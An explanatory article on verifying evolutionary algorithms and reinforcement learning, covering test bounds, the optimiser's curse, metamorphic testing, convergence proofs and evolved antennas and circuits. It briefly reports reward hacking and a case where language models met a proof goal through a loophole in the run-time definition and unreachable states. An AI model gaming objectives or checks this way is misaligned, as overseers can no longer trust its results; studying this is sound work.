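# Verification and assurance of evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning

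## How checking an optimiser differs from checking a classifier

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are computer methods that search for whatever scores best on some measure. Engineers use them to produce designs, programs and controllers that would be hard to write by hand. A classifier instead learns to reproduce answers that people already have, such as which skin photographs show a melanoma, so a tester can hold back some of those answers and count how often the classifier gets them wrong. An evolved bracket or a learned driving policy usually has no list of right answers to check against, and the search can also spoil the measurements a tester would like to rely on.

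The *optimiser* is the procedure that searches for candidates with a higher (or lower) *objective*, a number called fitness in evolutionary algorithms and reward in reinforcement learning. An *evaluator*, such as a simulator, a test suite or a physical measurement, computes that number for each candidate. The *product* is what the optimiser delivers for use.

### The two loops

Suppose an engineer wants a light bracket that can carry a given load. Each candidate design is a list of ten numbers, the thicknesses of the bracket's ten struts. An evolutionary algorithm first generates fifty brackets at random. A simulator scores each one, rewarding low weight and heavily penalising bending too far. The algorithm selects the ten best and makes fifty new brackets from them by copying them with small random changes (mutation) and mixing the numbers of two parents (crossover). It repeats the scoring,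 selection and variation for perhaps hundreds of rounds, called generations. Knowledge about brackets enters only through the choice of the ten numbers and the simulator.

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of choices, usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines this process by five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P (the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′), a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected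 value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA memorandum and one of the early statements of the problem, gives a small example in which a learner controls an automatic gearbox. The state consists of the car's speed, the engine's revolutions in steps of 500 per minute, and the current gear. The actions are to shift up, shift down or stay. The learner receives a large reward on reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time taken, and small rewards for speed along the way. It receives a large penalty if the car has not reached 30 metres per second after 40 seconds, and another for any action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high revolutions.

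The algorithm is basic Q-learning. It keeps a table of the current estimate of future discounted reward for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it takes a random action, which allows it to find better ones.

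Separately from the reward, van Wesel and Goodloe wrote down what the controller must and must not do. Leaving aside two requirements about the learning itself, the list runs:

- no shift down in first gear
- no shift up in fifth gear
- never drive the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute
- never let it fall below 1,000 in any gear but first
- no two shifts immediately in a row
- no shifting "too quickly"

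Such a list is a *specification*. *Verification* checks a product against its specification, for instance by showing that the controller never orders a downshift in first gear. *Validation* checks that the specification and the models behind it fit the real need, for example whether 6,000 is the right limit for this engine, or whether the simulated car accelerates as the real one does. *Assurance* is the wider work of giving people justified confidence in a system, often through an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) provides one template for such a case, a method called *AMLAS-RL*. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets its rules.

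### Checking a classifier

The developers of a classifier start from labelled cases, say 20,000 skin photographs with a diagnosis for each. They train the classifier on most of them and hold back the rest. They then run it on the held-back photographs and count the fraction on which its answer differs from the label. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Verification of the learned model* that verification aims to provide auditable evidence that the model will still meet its requirements on inputs absent from the training data. This evidence can come from comparing outputs with expected results or from mathematical proof.

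According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the uncertainty in a classifier's measured error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many cases. About 2,500 cases bring the standard deviation down to one percentage point, even when the true error rate is near one half, where the uncertainty is greatest.

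A sharper statement uses the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is r, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n independent cases is

Bin(k, n, r) = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

The tester takes the largest r for which this probability is still at least 5%. At any higher error rate, a result this good would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so r is an upper limit at 95% confidence. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) traces this bound to a tutorial by Langford and notes that it can be used to evaluate a classifier but not to train one. If the classifier makes no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − r)ⁿ and the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a case that *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) works out for any confidence level. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is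 close to 3/n. Three hundred test cases without an error therefore support a claim of less than 1% errors, and 3,000 support less than 0.1%.

Much of the bound's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of how the classifier works internally. It requires correct answers for comparison, independent test cases from the same source as the cases in use, and a classifier that nobody has adjusted in light of those test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the same reasoning fails on training data, because the classifier depends on those cases and its average error on them therefore estimates the training error rather than the error on new cases. Van Wesel and Goodloe regard the assumption of independent, identically distributed samples as always false to some degree, because the data in use rarely match the training data exactly.

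### What gives way when the product comes from a search

A tester has no labels to check an optimiser against. Nobody has the correct ten thicknesses for the bracket, or a table of the right gear for each state. If they did, there would be little reason to search. A tester can still check whether a product breaks a rule or beats the previous design, but cannot count wrong answers. Software testers call this the lack of a complete *test oracle*, a means of deciding whether an output is correct.

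The gearbox's reward only partly overlaps with its specification. The reward penalises breaking the gearbox, but not shifting twice in a row or too quickly, so a controller that switches rapidly back and forth between third and fourth gear loses reward only to the extent that this slows the car. A high score on new simulated drives would not reveal the problem, because the score leaves out the same requirements.

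Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applies a set of problem categories from machine learning safety research to evolutionary methods. A fitness function may describe the goal correctly but ignore damage done along the way, as when a robot knocks over a vase while reaching its destination. It may also fail to capture the goal at all. A cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans up can do well by making new messes. This second fault is called reward hacking, or more generally exploiting the evaluator, and later sections give cases from practice. Lehman observes that experimenters usually deal with it by patching the fitness function until the behaviour looks right. Because they do this before running the experiment they publish, the published record probably understates how common the fault is.

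Even an evaluator with no systematic error gives misleading results when its scores are used to select designs. For example, if 10,000 designs all have a true value of zero, and the evaluator adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each, every score is unbiased, but the highest will be about 3.85 on average. On a new test with an independent error, the same design will average zero.

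Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures, in which the winner looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations with three alternatives and by 1.54 with ten. For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.86 at n = 10,000 and about 4.87 at a million. A companion formula puts the spread of the winning score at only about 0.3 for 10,000 designs, so nearly every such search will produce an inflated winner.

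The proof does not assume equal designs or normal errors. W is the design with the highest score, and B is the truly best design. W's score is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's, so the evaluator overrates W by at least as much as it overrates B. The amount by which it overrates B averages zero, because B does not depend on the scores, so the amount by which it overrates W must average zero or more. This inflation is largest when the designs are equally good. It shrinks when one design is clearly better than the rest, because the search mostly picks that design, and also when the errors of different designs rise and fall together.

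Retesting a design reduces random error in its score but does not correct a fixed flaw in the evaluator. If the bracket simulator leaves out buckling, a design with struts that are far too thin will score well on every run, so the search will move towards such designs. Catching the flaw requires a different evaluator, such as a better simulator, a physical load test, or an engineer who inspects the struts.

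A classifier's classification of one photograph normally has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a gearbox controller that shifts at the wrong moment changes the speed and revolutions it has to handle a second later. Marzari and colleagues treat a policy's influence on the distribution of states it encounters as the main difference from supervised learning. They note that a policy can pass every local check and still reach an unsafe state because errors add up over a long run.

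If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs contain at least one error. The same calculation applies to a classifier labelling 100 photographs, but the consequences of an error differ. The classifier gets one photograph wrong on average, and the other 99 are unaffected. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the opposite extreme, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and every step from there on counts as lost. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the expected loss is about 37 steps instead of one.

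Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that copies an expert, and errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, can in the worst case make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it runs on its own. An accurate error rate on held-back expert data may therefore not apply to the states the policy itself visits. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reaches, adds these to the training data and trains again. If the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

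Real systems depart in both directions from the model of equal and independent steps. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandons his earlier assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate through a task, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a falling rate for every model in the data. The constant-rate model therefore underestimates an agent's success on tasks longer than the length at which it succeeds half the time, and overestimates its success on shorter ones.

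A tester can recover part of the classifier's bound by counting whole runs instead of single decisions. The tester fixes the policy, draws the starting conditions as they would occur in use, lets the policy act to the end, and records whether the run broke the specification. The runs can be independent even though the steps within each run are not. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) similarly applies the same binomial bound, counting how many newly sampled scenarios leave a predicted set of reachable states. If n fresh runs show no failure, the failure rate per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

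Repeated trials can put a useful upper limit on a policy's failure rate, but a low limit takes many runs. Five thousand runs without a failure support a limit of 0.06%, while a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The count starts again whenever the policy changes. If developers use the results to choose between policies, the trials become part of the evaluator and the optimiser's curse applies to them as well. Lehman notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics may have no separate test, because the situations used for training also serve as the test set. A limit obtained in a simulator applies only to the failure rate in that simulator.

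### Where the contrast blurs

Classifiers are also products of optimisation. Training adjusts a network to lower a loss, and Lehman points out that accuracy is itself only a proxy for the real goal. A bank that sorts applicants by creditworthiness wants sound and lawful lending, but a model may become more accurate by relying on traits that the law forbids the bank to use. A team that tries hundreds of classifiers on one test set and reports the best has run a small search with the test set as evaluator, so its reported score is inflated in the same way as that of the best of the 10,000 designs.

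The four difficulties do not always occur together. The evolved bracket has no labels and results from heavy selection, but it does not determine the loads it bears. The policy that Ross and colleagues study has plenty of labels from the expert, but it still changes its own inputs. In one respect, a controller is easier to check than a classifier. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that during operation nobody usually knows the true label of the image a classifier is given, so its output can't be compared with the right answer, whereas a monitor can immediately detect that a controller in first gear has ordered a downshift.

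The practical difference is that a held-back test set can show a good deal about a classifier, provided its labels are sound, but less about an optimiser's product. The test set doesn't show whether the optimiser's objective was the right one, and often doesn't show whether the evaluator was accurate.

### Optimiser, evaluator and product

There are then three things that someone could check, and it is seldom necessary to trust all of them equally.

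Once the gearbox has finished learning and its designers freeze the table, a checker can examine it completely. If speeds run from 0 to 50 metres per second in whole numbers, with eleven bands of engine revolutions and five gears, there are 51 × 11 × 5 = 2,805 states. A short program can go through all of them and confirm that the chosen action is never a downshift in first gear or an upshift in fifth. Assurance on these two rules then depends on the rules and the short program being correct, even if the Q-learning code had a bug or the simulator was crude. If a neural network replaces the table, the checker must still determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, but Marzari and colleagues warn that exact answers can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

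The limit on engine revolutions is harder to check because it concerns what happens after the shift, which cannot be determined from the table without a model of the car. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning such a model alongside the policy and then verifying a probabilistic version of the rule, for example that the chance of exceeding 6,000 revolutions is at most 10⁻⁵. The result is only as good as the model, so the evaluator, or any simulator that replaces it in the check, must also be shown to be trustworthy. It also needs monitoring, because real conditions may change and no longer match it. The gearbox analysis assumes slopes of no more than 20% and sensors accurate to within 5%. An accelerometer can detect a steeper slope, but sensor accuracy is harder to confirm from inside the car. The tools for this kind of check are also less developed. In 2026 Marzari and colleagues still found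 that methods for single decisions were the most mature and that methods for whole runs had no standard benchmarks.

An optimiser that keeps learning in use may change after it has been verified, so the earlier verification may no longer apply. It also explores by sometimes choosing actions at random. If ε is 0.05 and the random choice falls equally on the three actions, the learner orders a downshift on roughly one step in sixty in first gear, however good its table has become. Lehman makes the same observation about evolution on real robots, where a small mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe. Q-learning has a proof of convergence under suitable conditions, but that proof covers the table's final values, not what the car does while learning. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore move the check into operation. A monitor either re-examines the entries that each update has changed or intercepts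 forbidden actions before they reach the gearbox and makes the learner choose again. They prefer interception for safety, and it leaves the learner freer to explore, but it ties the monitor closely to the system it guards. It also works only for rules that can be stated exactly, unlike their example, "Do not behave erratically".

The claim that no better product exists always depends on the optimiser. Inspection can show that a bracket is light enough and strong enough, but not that the search worked correctly. A fault in a genetic algorithm is hard to notice because the algorithm still returns a plausible bracket.

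## Testing a genetic algorithm when the right answer is unknown

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that, like the bracket search, uses crossover as well as mutation. Two runs of a correct program usually end with different candidates, so a tester cannot check a result by comparing it with a stored one. Fixing the random numbers makes a run repeatable, but a match then shows only that the program's behaviour has not changed. Even when a problem's answer is known, a correct program may not find it. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (Rounds and Kanewala, 2018) gives the example of Ackley's function, a standard test problem with many local minima, where the algorithm may settle in one of them and never reach the true minimum.

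A genetic algorithm with a bug can still improve its score. Mutation and selection can still find better candidates if a bug disables crossover. If a bug makes selection favour worse candidates, random changes still occasionally produce a good one, so the best score so far still improves. Rounds and Kanewala found this selection bug in their own program with one of their new tests. The program was meant to minimise a function but favoured parents with high values.

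### Comparing outputs with each other

Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, does not require the tester to know the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both the original and changed inputs, and checks whether the outputs differ as expected. The expected relationship between the inputs and outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

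Ackley's function treats all its coordinates alike, so the inputs (6.4, 2.5, 1.25) and (1.25, 2.5, 6.4) must give the same value. A tester can check this without knowing that the value is about 13.24. Not every function has this property. The Quartic function multiplies the fourth power of each coordinate by that coordinate's position in the list, and reversing (0.25, 0.5, 1.28) changed its output from about 9.9 to 4.6.

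For a program with random behaviour, the tester runs each input many times, typically 20 in this study, and applies a statistical test to the two samples of outputs. Rounds and Kanewala drew 17 relations from the literature on genetic algorithms. Five concern the fitness functions, three the operators (mutation, crossover and selection) and nine the whole algorithm. Among them are these, where lower fitness is better:

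- Raising the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.9 should increase the average difference between a candidate and its mutated copy.
- Putting copies of the ideal solution into a population should improve the average fitness of the candidates that selection picks. A merely good solution will do if nobody knows the ideal one.
- Raising the population size from 5 to 500 should improve the average final fitness.
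- Stopping at a fitness of 0.5 instead of 0.05 should give worse results in fewer generations.
- Setting the mutation and replacement rates to zero should give worse results than setting both to 0.5, because the search then has only its random starting candidates.

To measure how well the relations find bugs, Rounds and Kanewala used a tool to make 182 faulty copies of their program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, a reversed condition or a deleted function call. A test counted as catching a bug if it passed on the original and failed, crashed or timed out on the copy. They repeated this with 160 faulty copies of a program written by other researchers.

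| Tests | Bugs caught in their own program (of 182) | Bugs caught in the second program (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional unit tests with known outputs | 60 | 70 |
| Metamorphic relations | 147 | 105 |
| Both together | 152 | 109 |

Part of the gap comes from coverage. In the first program, the unit tests ran 87 of 194 lines and the relations ran 169. The relations still caught more bugs per line run, about 0.87 compared with 0.69 for the unit tests. In the part of the program that contains the genetic algorithm, 27 of 117 bugs were not caught by any test. The paper attributes most misses to lines that no test ran, although it reports 59 misses in its text and 30 in its table. Some planted changes are also impossible to catch because they don't change the program's behaviour.

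Rounds and Kanewala think the lower rate on the second program, 66% against 81% on the first, suggests that they had partly fitted the relations to their own code. The planted errors were also one-line slips, which are the easiest to plant, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the relations would catch the mistake of a programmer who misunderstood the algorithm and consistently implemented the wrong method.

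The relations also raised false alarms. Running for 5,000 generations instead of 50 should improve the result, but on the corrected program this relation failed in 7 of 10 trials on Ackley's function and 6 of 10 on the Quartic function. Rounds and Kanewala suspect that the search got stuck in these trials, so the extra generations didn't help. The relation never failed on the Rosenbrock function, which they chose for its single minimum. Another relation, based on common advice that the mutation rate should be lower than the replacement rate, failed in 18 of 30 trials. A relation can therefore fail because of a bug or because of a mistaken belief about how the algorithm behaves, and the tester has to work out which.

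### How many runs are enough

In a 2014 guide cited by Rounds and Kanewala, Arcuri and Briand argue for statistical tests whenever software relies on randomised algorithms. When a relation predicts an improvement, the program passes if the test rejects the hypothesis of no difference. At the usual 5% level, a program with a bug that removes the improvement altogether still passes about one time in twenty.

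A correct program can also fail the test if the improvement is small compared with the spread between runs. By the standard formula for a one-sided test, 20 runs per sample give about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations equally often takes about 310. A relation that predicts no change needs a different test, because finding no difference may only mean there were too few runs. The tester must set a tolerance and show that the difference lies within it.

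Engineers face the same questions when they compare two optimisers, or one optimiser before and after a change to its code. With thousands of runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so they should also report an effect size. One common choice is the probability that a random run of optimiser A beats a random run of optimiser B, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For example, if lower scores are better, and three runs of A end at 5, 7 and 9 while three runs of B end at 6, 8 and 10, A wins six of the nine pairings and the effect size is 0.67.

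### What convergence proofs establish

Mathematical proof can establish some properties of an optimiser that no number of runs can. Rudolph proved in 1994 that the canonical genetic algorithm, in which each generation replaces the last, does not converge to the best solution, but that a version which always keeps the best candidate found so far does.

Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so any population can follow any other with at least some small probability δ. A population that contains the optimum therefore has at least a δ chance of losing it in the next generation, so the probability of holding the optimum cannot approach 1. If the algorithm keeps its best candidate, it cannot lose the optimum after finding it. The probability that it has not found the optimum after t generations is at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

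This guarantee is weak in practice because δ can be tiny. For a single parent of 100 bits, all of them wrong, and a mutation rate of 1/100, the chance of correcting every bit at once is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Random guessing also converges, in about 10³⁰ guesses on average. The theorem would still apply to Rounds and Kanewala's program, even with its reversed selection, if it mutated its candidates and kept a correct record of the best one.

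### How long the simplest evolutionary algorithm takes

Run-time analysis is the study of how many evaluations an optimiser needs. The standard example is the (1+1) EA, which has one parent and one offspring. In *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024), the algorithm starts from a random string of n bits, flips each bit independently with probability 1/n, and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. In the OneMax problem, the score is the number of ones in the string.

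Suppose the string has i ones, and so n − i zeros. The chance that one particular zero flips and every other bit stays the same is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Any of the n − i zeros will do, so the chance of an improvement is at least (n − i)/(en), and the expected wait for one is at most en/(n − i). The score never falls, so the algorithm waits at most once at each level. Adding the waits from i = 0 to i = n − 1 gives

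E[T] ≤ en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = e·n·Hₙ,

where Hₙ is the n-th harmonic number. For n = 100, H₁₀₀ is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations.

*Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) adds that the chance of needing (1 + δ)·e·n·ln n evaluations or more is at most n^(−δ), for any δ ≥ 0. With n = 100 and δ = 1, at most 1% of runs should need more than about 2,500 evaluations. This gives testers a known answer to check a randomised optimiser against, which is rare. An implementation that averages 3,000 evaluations over many runs on OneMax at this size has a bug.

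A program that finishes too quickly is also suspect, since it may be miscounting its evaluations. At n = 100, lower bounds are less useful for catching this. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves a minimum of en ln n − en ln ln n − 3en for a broad class of mutation-based algorithms, but that is only about 21 evaluations at this size. For the (1+1) EA, *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds to a term proportional to n.

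### Certificates in exact arithmetic

For very long strings, the best mutation rate has long been known to be 1/n, where n is the string length. In *Signed Sensitivity of Expected Hitting Time to Mutation Rate*, Wang (2026) studies how the rate affects the expected time to reach the optimum at a fixed length. Writing the rate as c/n, Wang proves by hand that on OneMax a small increase in c shortens this time from every starting point when c is below 1. At c = 1, this still holds except when the string has only one zero left. The best fixed rate from a random start is therefore slightly higher than 1/n.

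When the bits have different weights, the equations are harder to solve, and Wang uses mathematical certificates, which are data that a checker can use to confirm a claim. The expected time from any string equals one step plus the average expected time from the strings that step can lead to. Wang puts a table of approximate times and a table of their rates of change into the equations and computes how far the values are from satisfying them. These differences limit the error in the tables. If an approximate rate of change is negative by more than its possible error, the true rate is also negative.

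In one six-bit example, the certificate covers 57 of the 63 non-optimal strings for every c from 1023/1024 to 1025/1024. The calculations use exact fractions because a rounding error could change a sign. A program that shares no code with the main one confirmed the bounds.

### Machine-checked proofs about learning algorithms

A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, point out that work on provably safe reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learning algorithm is implemented correctly. As a first step towards removing that assumption, they used Coq to prove that two classical methods, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to an optimal policy.

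Value iteration keeps a table V of the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it by

V′(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Applying this update to two different tables multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Repeating the update therefore brings every starting table closer to the same final one, which holds the values of the best policy. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size. The proof requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

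Q-learning, the method in the gearbox example, has to learn from samples instead. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) laid part of the groundwork by proving a general theorem about noisy step-by-step estimates in Coq. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, then completed the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1, using Lean. Earlier errors motivated the work. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdrew a major result, and a textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap.

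The theorem's conditions are narrow. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The learner must also choose its actions by one fixed policy that keeps reaching every state-action pair. The theorem does not cover the gearbox learner, which usually takes the action with the highest entry and so changes its behaviour as the table changes. Zhang expects that covering such learners will require major additions.

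These proofs also concern mathematical descriptions of the algorithms. Zhang's definitions use exact real numbers, whereas a program in a car uses rounded ones and may have bugs. *TorchLean* (2026) brings Markov decision processes and neural networks into Lean but leaves external simulators outside the proof. Lean checks the format of the recorded runs, but the user must still trust the simulator that produced them.

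*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, October 2026) reports that language models designed optimisers and proved run-time bounds for them in Lean. In November 2025, Zhang had judged that language models could not do this without much human help. The proofs use drift analysis, which *Drift Analysis* (Lengler, 2017) introduces with a simple theorem: if the remaining distance to the goal falls by at least δ per step on average, the expected time is at most the starting distance divided by δ. Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 ended with a complete proof. On a new problem for which the (1+1) EA needs exponential time, a model designed an algorithm with a proven bound of order n². Some bounds were loose. For a close variant of the (1+1) EA on OneMax, the model proved a bound of order n³, although the true time is of order n log n.

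### A correct proof for the wrong objective

Two of Lehre's completed runs concerned finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, an NP-hard problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. In one run, the model's algorithm tests every pair of points to learn the network, works out the answer without further queries, and submits it. The proven bound, of order n³, is correct because the definition of run time counts only queries and puts no limit on the work between them. An earlier version of the system required each algorithm to differ from random search, and one design met this requirement through states it never reached. Lean accepted these proofs because the formal statements were true, even though they did not express what Lehre wanted.

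A convergence proof for Q-learning likewise guarantees that the algorithm converges to the best Q-table for the reward function as written. A learner controlling a gearbox that had converged would still shift twice in a row whenever that earned more reward.

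## Evolved designs accepted on test results: an antenna, software patches and GPU code

Engineers rarely have a proof that an evolved product does its job, so they usually build or run it, test it, and accept it if it passes. This worked well for a radio antenna that NASA flew in 2006, but most of the accepted bug fixes evolved by a program called GenProg were wrong. The main difference is that GenProg's search had already optimised against the tests used to accept its fixes, whereas the antenna was accepted on new tests.

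### The Space Technology 5 antenna

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a three-month NASA mission to test miniature equipment on three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the mission, a helix of four wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and an antenna company, evolved an alternative.

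The mission's specification required the antenna's gain, which is the strength of its signal in a given direction, to be at least 0 dBic everywhere between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis. Zero dBic is the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. The voltage standing wave ratio, which indicates how much power the antenna reflects back to the transmitter, had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, and at 1.2 less than 1% of the power comes back. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm in both height and diameter.

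Each candidate was a set of instructions for building one arm of the antenna from wire, starting from a short feed wire. "Forward" added a piece of wire of a given length, and three kinds of rotation changed the direction of the next piece. The instructions formed a tree, so the wire could branch. The software then added three copies of the arm at right angles to complete the antenna. The team also ran a second algorithm with a simpler encoding that did not allow branches. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) report in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly when built.

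A simulator calculated the gain at 5° intervals and the standing wave ratio at both frequencies. The algorithm then minimised

F = (standing wave score) × (gain error) × (outlier score).

The first factor put strong pressure on candidates to meet the limits of 1.2 and 1.5, weaker pressure to go slightly below them, and no pressure to go below 1.1. The second measured how far the gain was from its target, and the third counted the directions in which the gain fell below the required minimum.

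The resulting antenna met the requirements. It was already in flight-qualification testing, which checks that hardware is fit for launch and space, when NASA changed the orbit. The satellites were to travel as secondary cargo on a large rocket, but no such ride was available in time, according to Webb, Carlisle and Slavin in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*. NASA switched to a smaller rocket, the Pegasus XL. *Space Technology 5*, by Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, reports that the Pegasus could not reach the original orbit, which went out to about 35,000 km, so NASA chose one between 300 and 4,500 km.

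In the new orbit, the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, at all angles up to 40° from its axis. The four-armed design still met its original specification, but it could not meet this new requirement because its symmetry left it with no signal along the axis.

The team changed the encoding to a single arm without branches, partly because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely. They also replaced the outlier score with a smoothness score, based on how much the gain varied around the axis, because the satellites spin. The new gain score gave each direction a penalty:

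- zero if the gain reached the target
- target − gain if the gain was between the minimum and the target
- (target − minimum) + 3 × (minimum − gain) if it was below the minimum

At 60° from the axis, for example, the target was 2 dBic and the minimum was 0. The penalty was 1 point for a gain of 1 dBic and 2 + 3 = 5 points for a gain of −1 dBic. The algorithm multiplied each penalty by a weight and added up the results. The weights were much higher between 40° and 80° than near the axis. The target was 2 decibels above what the mission required, so a design that met it would have a margin that could absorb some error in the simulator.

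Within a month of the change, the team had evolved new antennas and built prototypes. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, confirmed that the chosen design met the revised requirements. The team also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two helix antennas, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The plot of these measurements labels the evolved antenna ST5-104.33, but the one that flew was ST5-33-142-7, so the efficiency figures may be for a related design.

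*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that NASA approved one of the new designs and installed flight-qualified versions on the satellites. Three copies flew between March 22 and June 30, 2006, and NASA's *Enabling Technologies* lists the result as "Operated well within specification."

The evidence that the evolved antenna was better than the helix is weaker than the efficiency figures suggest. When Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the first version for an award in 2004, they wrote that their antenna had met the mission's requirements and the contractor's had not, but the abstract in the same entry calls the two comparable in performance. NASA flew one of each on every satellite and connected both equally to the radio, so the flight tested them as a pair. However, the mission's communications lead said in Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for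 Space* that the project would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if it had known about them earlier.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Despite the antenna's good record, physical measurement is not always more trustworthy than simulation, as an experiment by Thompson (1997) shows. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip, which has logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It could use 100 cells but had no clock, although each cell responds in a few nanoseconds and the tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

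Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the cells. A computer loaded the bits onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage over each half-second burst. The fitness was

(1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|,

which is high when the circuit gives clearly different voltages for the two tones. With both constants set to 1, small frequency effects in the measurement rewarded circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. Thompson therefore adjusted the constants so that these useless circuits scored zero. This is an example of the patching that Lehman describes, although Thompson reported it.

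After about 4,100 generations of 50 candidates, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed, and found only 32. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though that cell's own output went nowhere. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

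The circuit worked across the range of temperatures during evolution, roughly 26 to 36 °C on the chip's case. Its output was no longer steady at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

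The voltage readings were accurate, and the circuit did distinguish the tones. But every reading came from the same corner of one chip in one laboratory, so the fitness score did not favour circuits that would work elsewhere. To address this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought this had a good chance of working but noted that no experiment could cover every combination of conditions.

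*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* treats the same freedom as an advantage, because circuits tested in the real world can use stable features of their surroundings that the experimenter never specified. It is an advantage only if those features are still present when someone uses the circuit.

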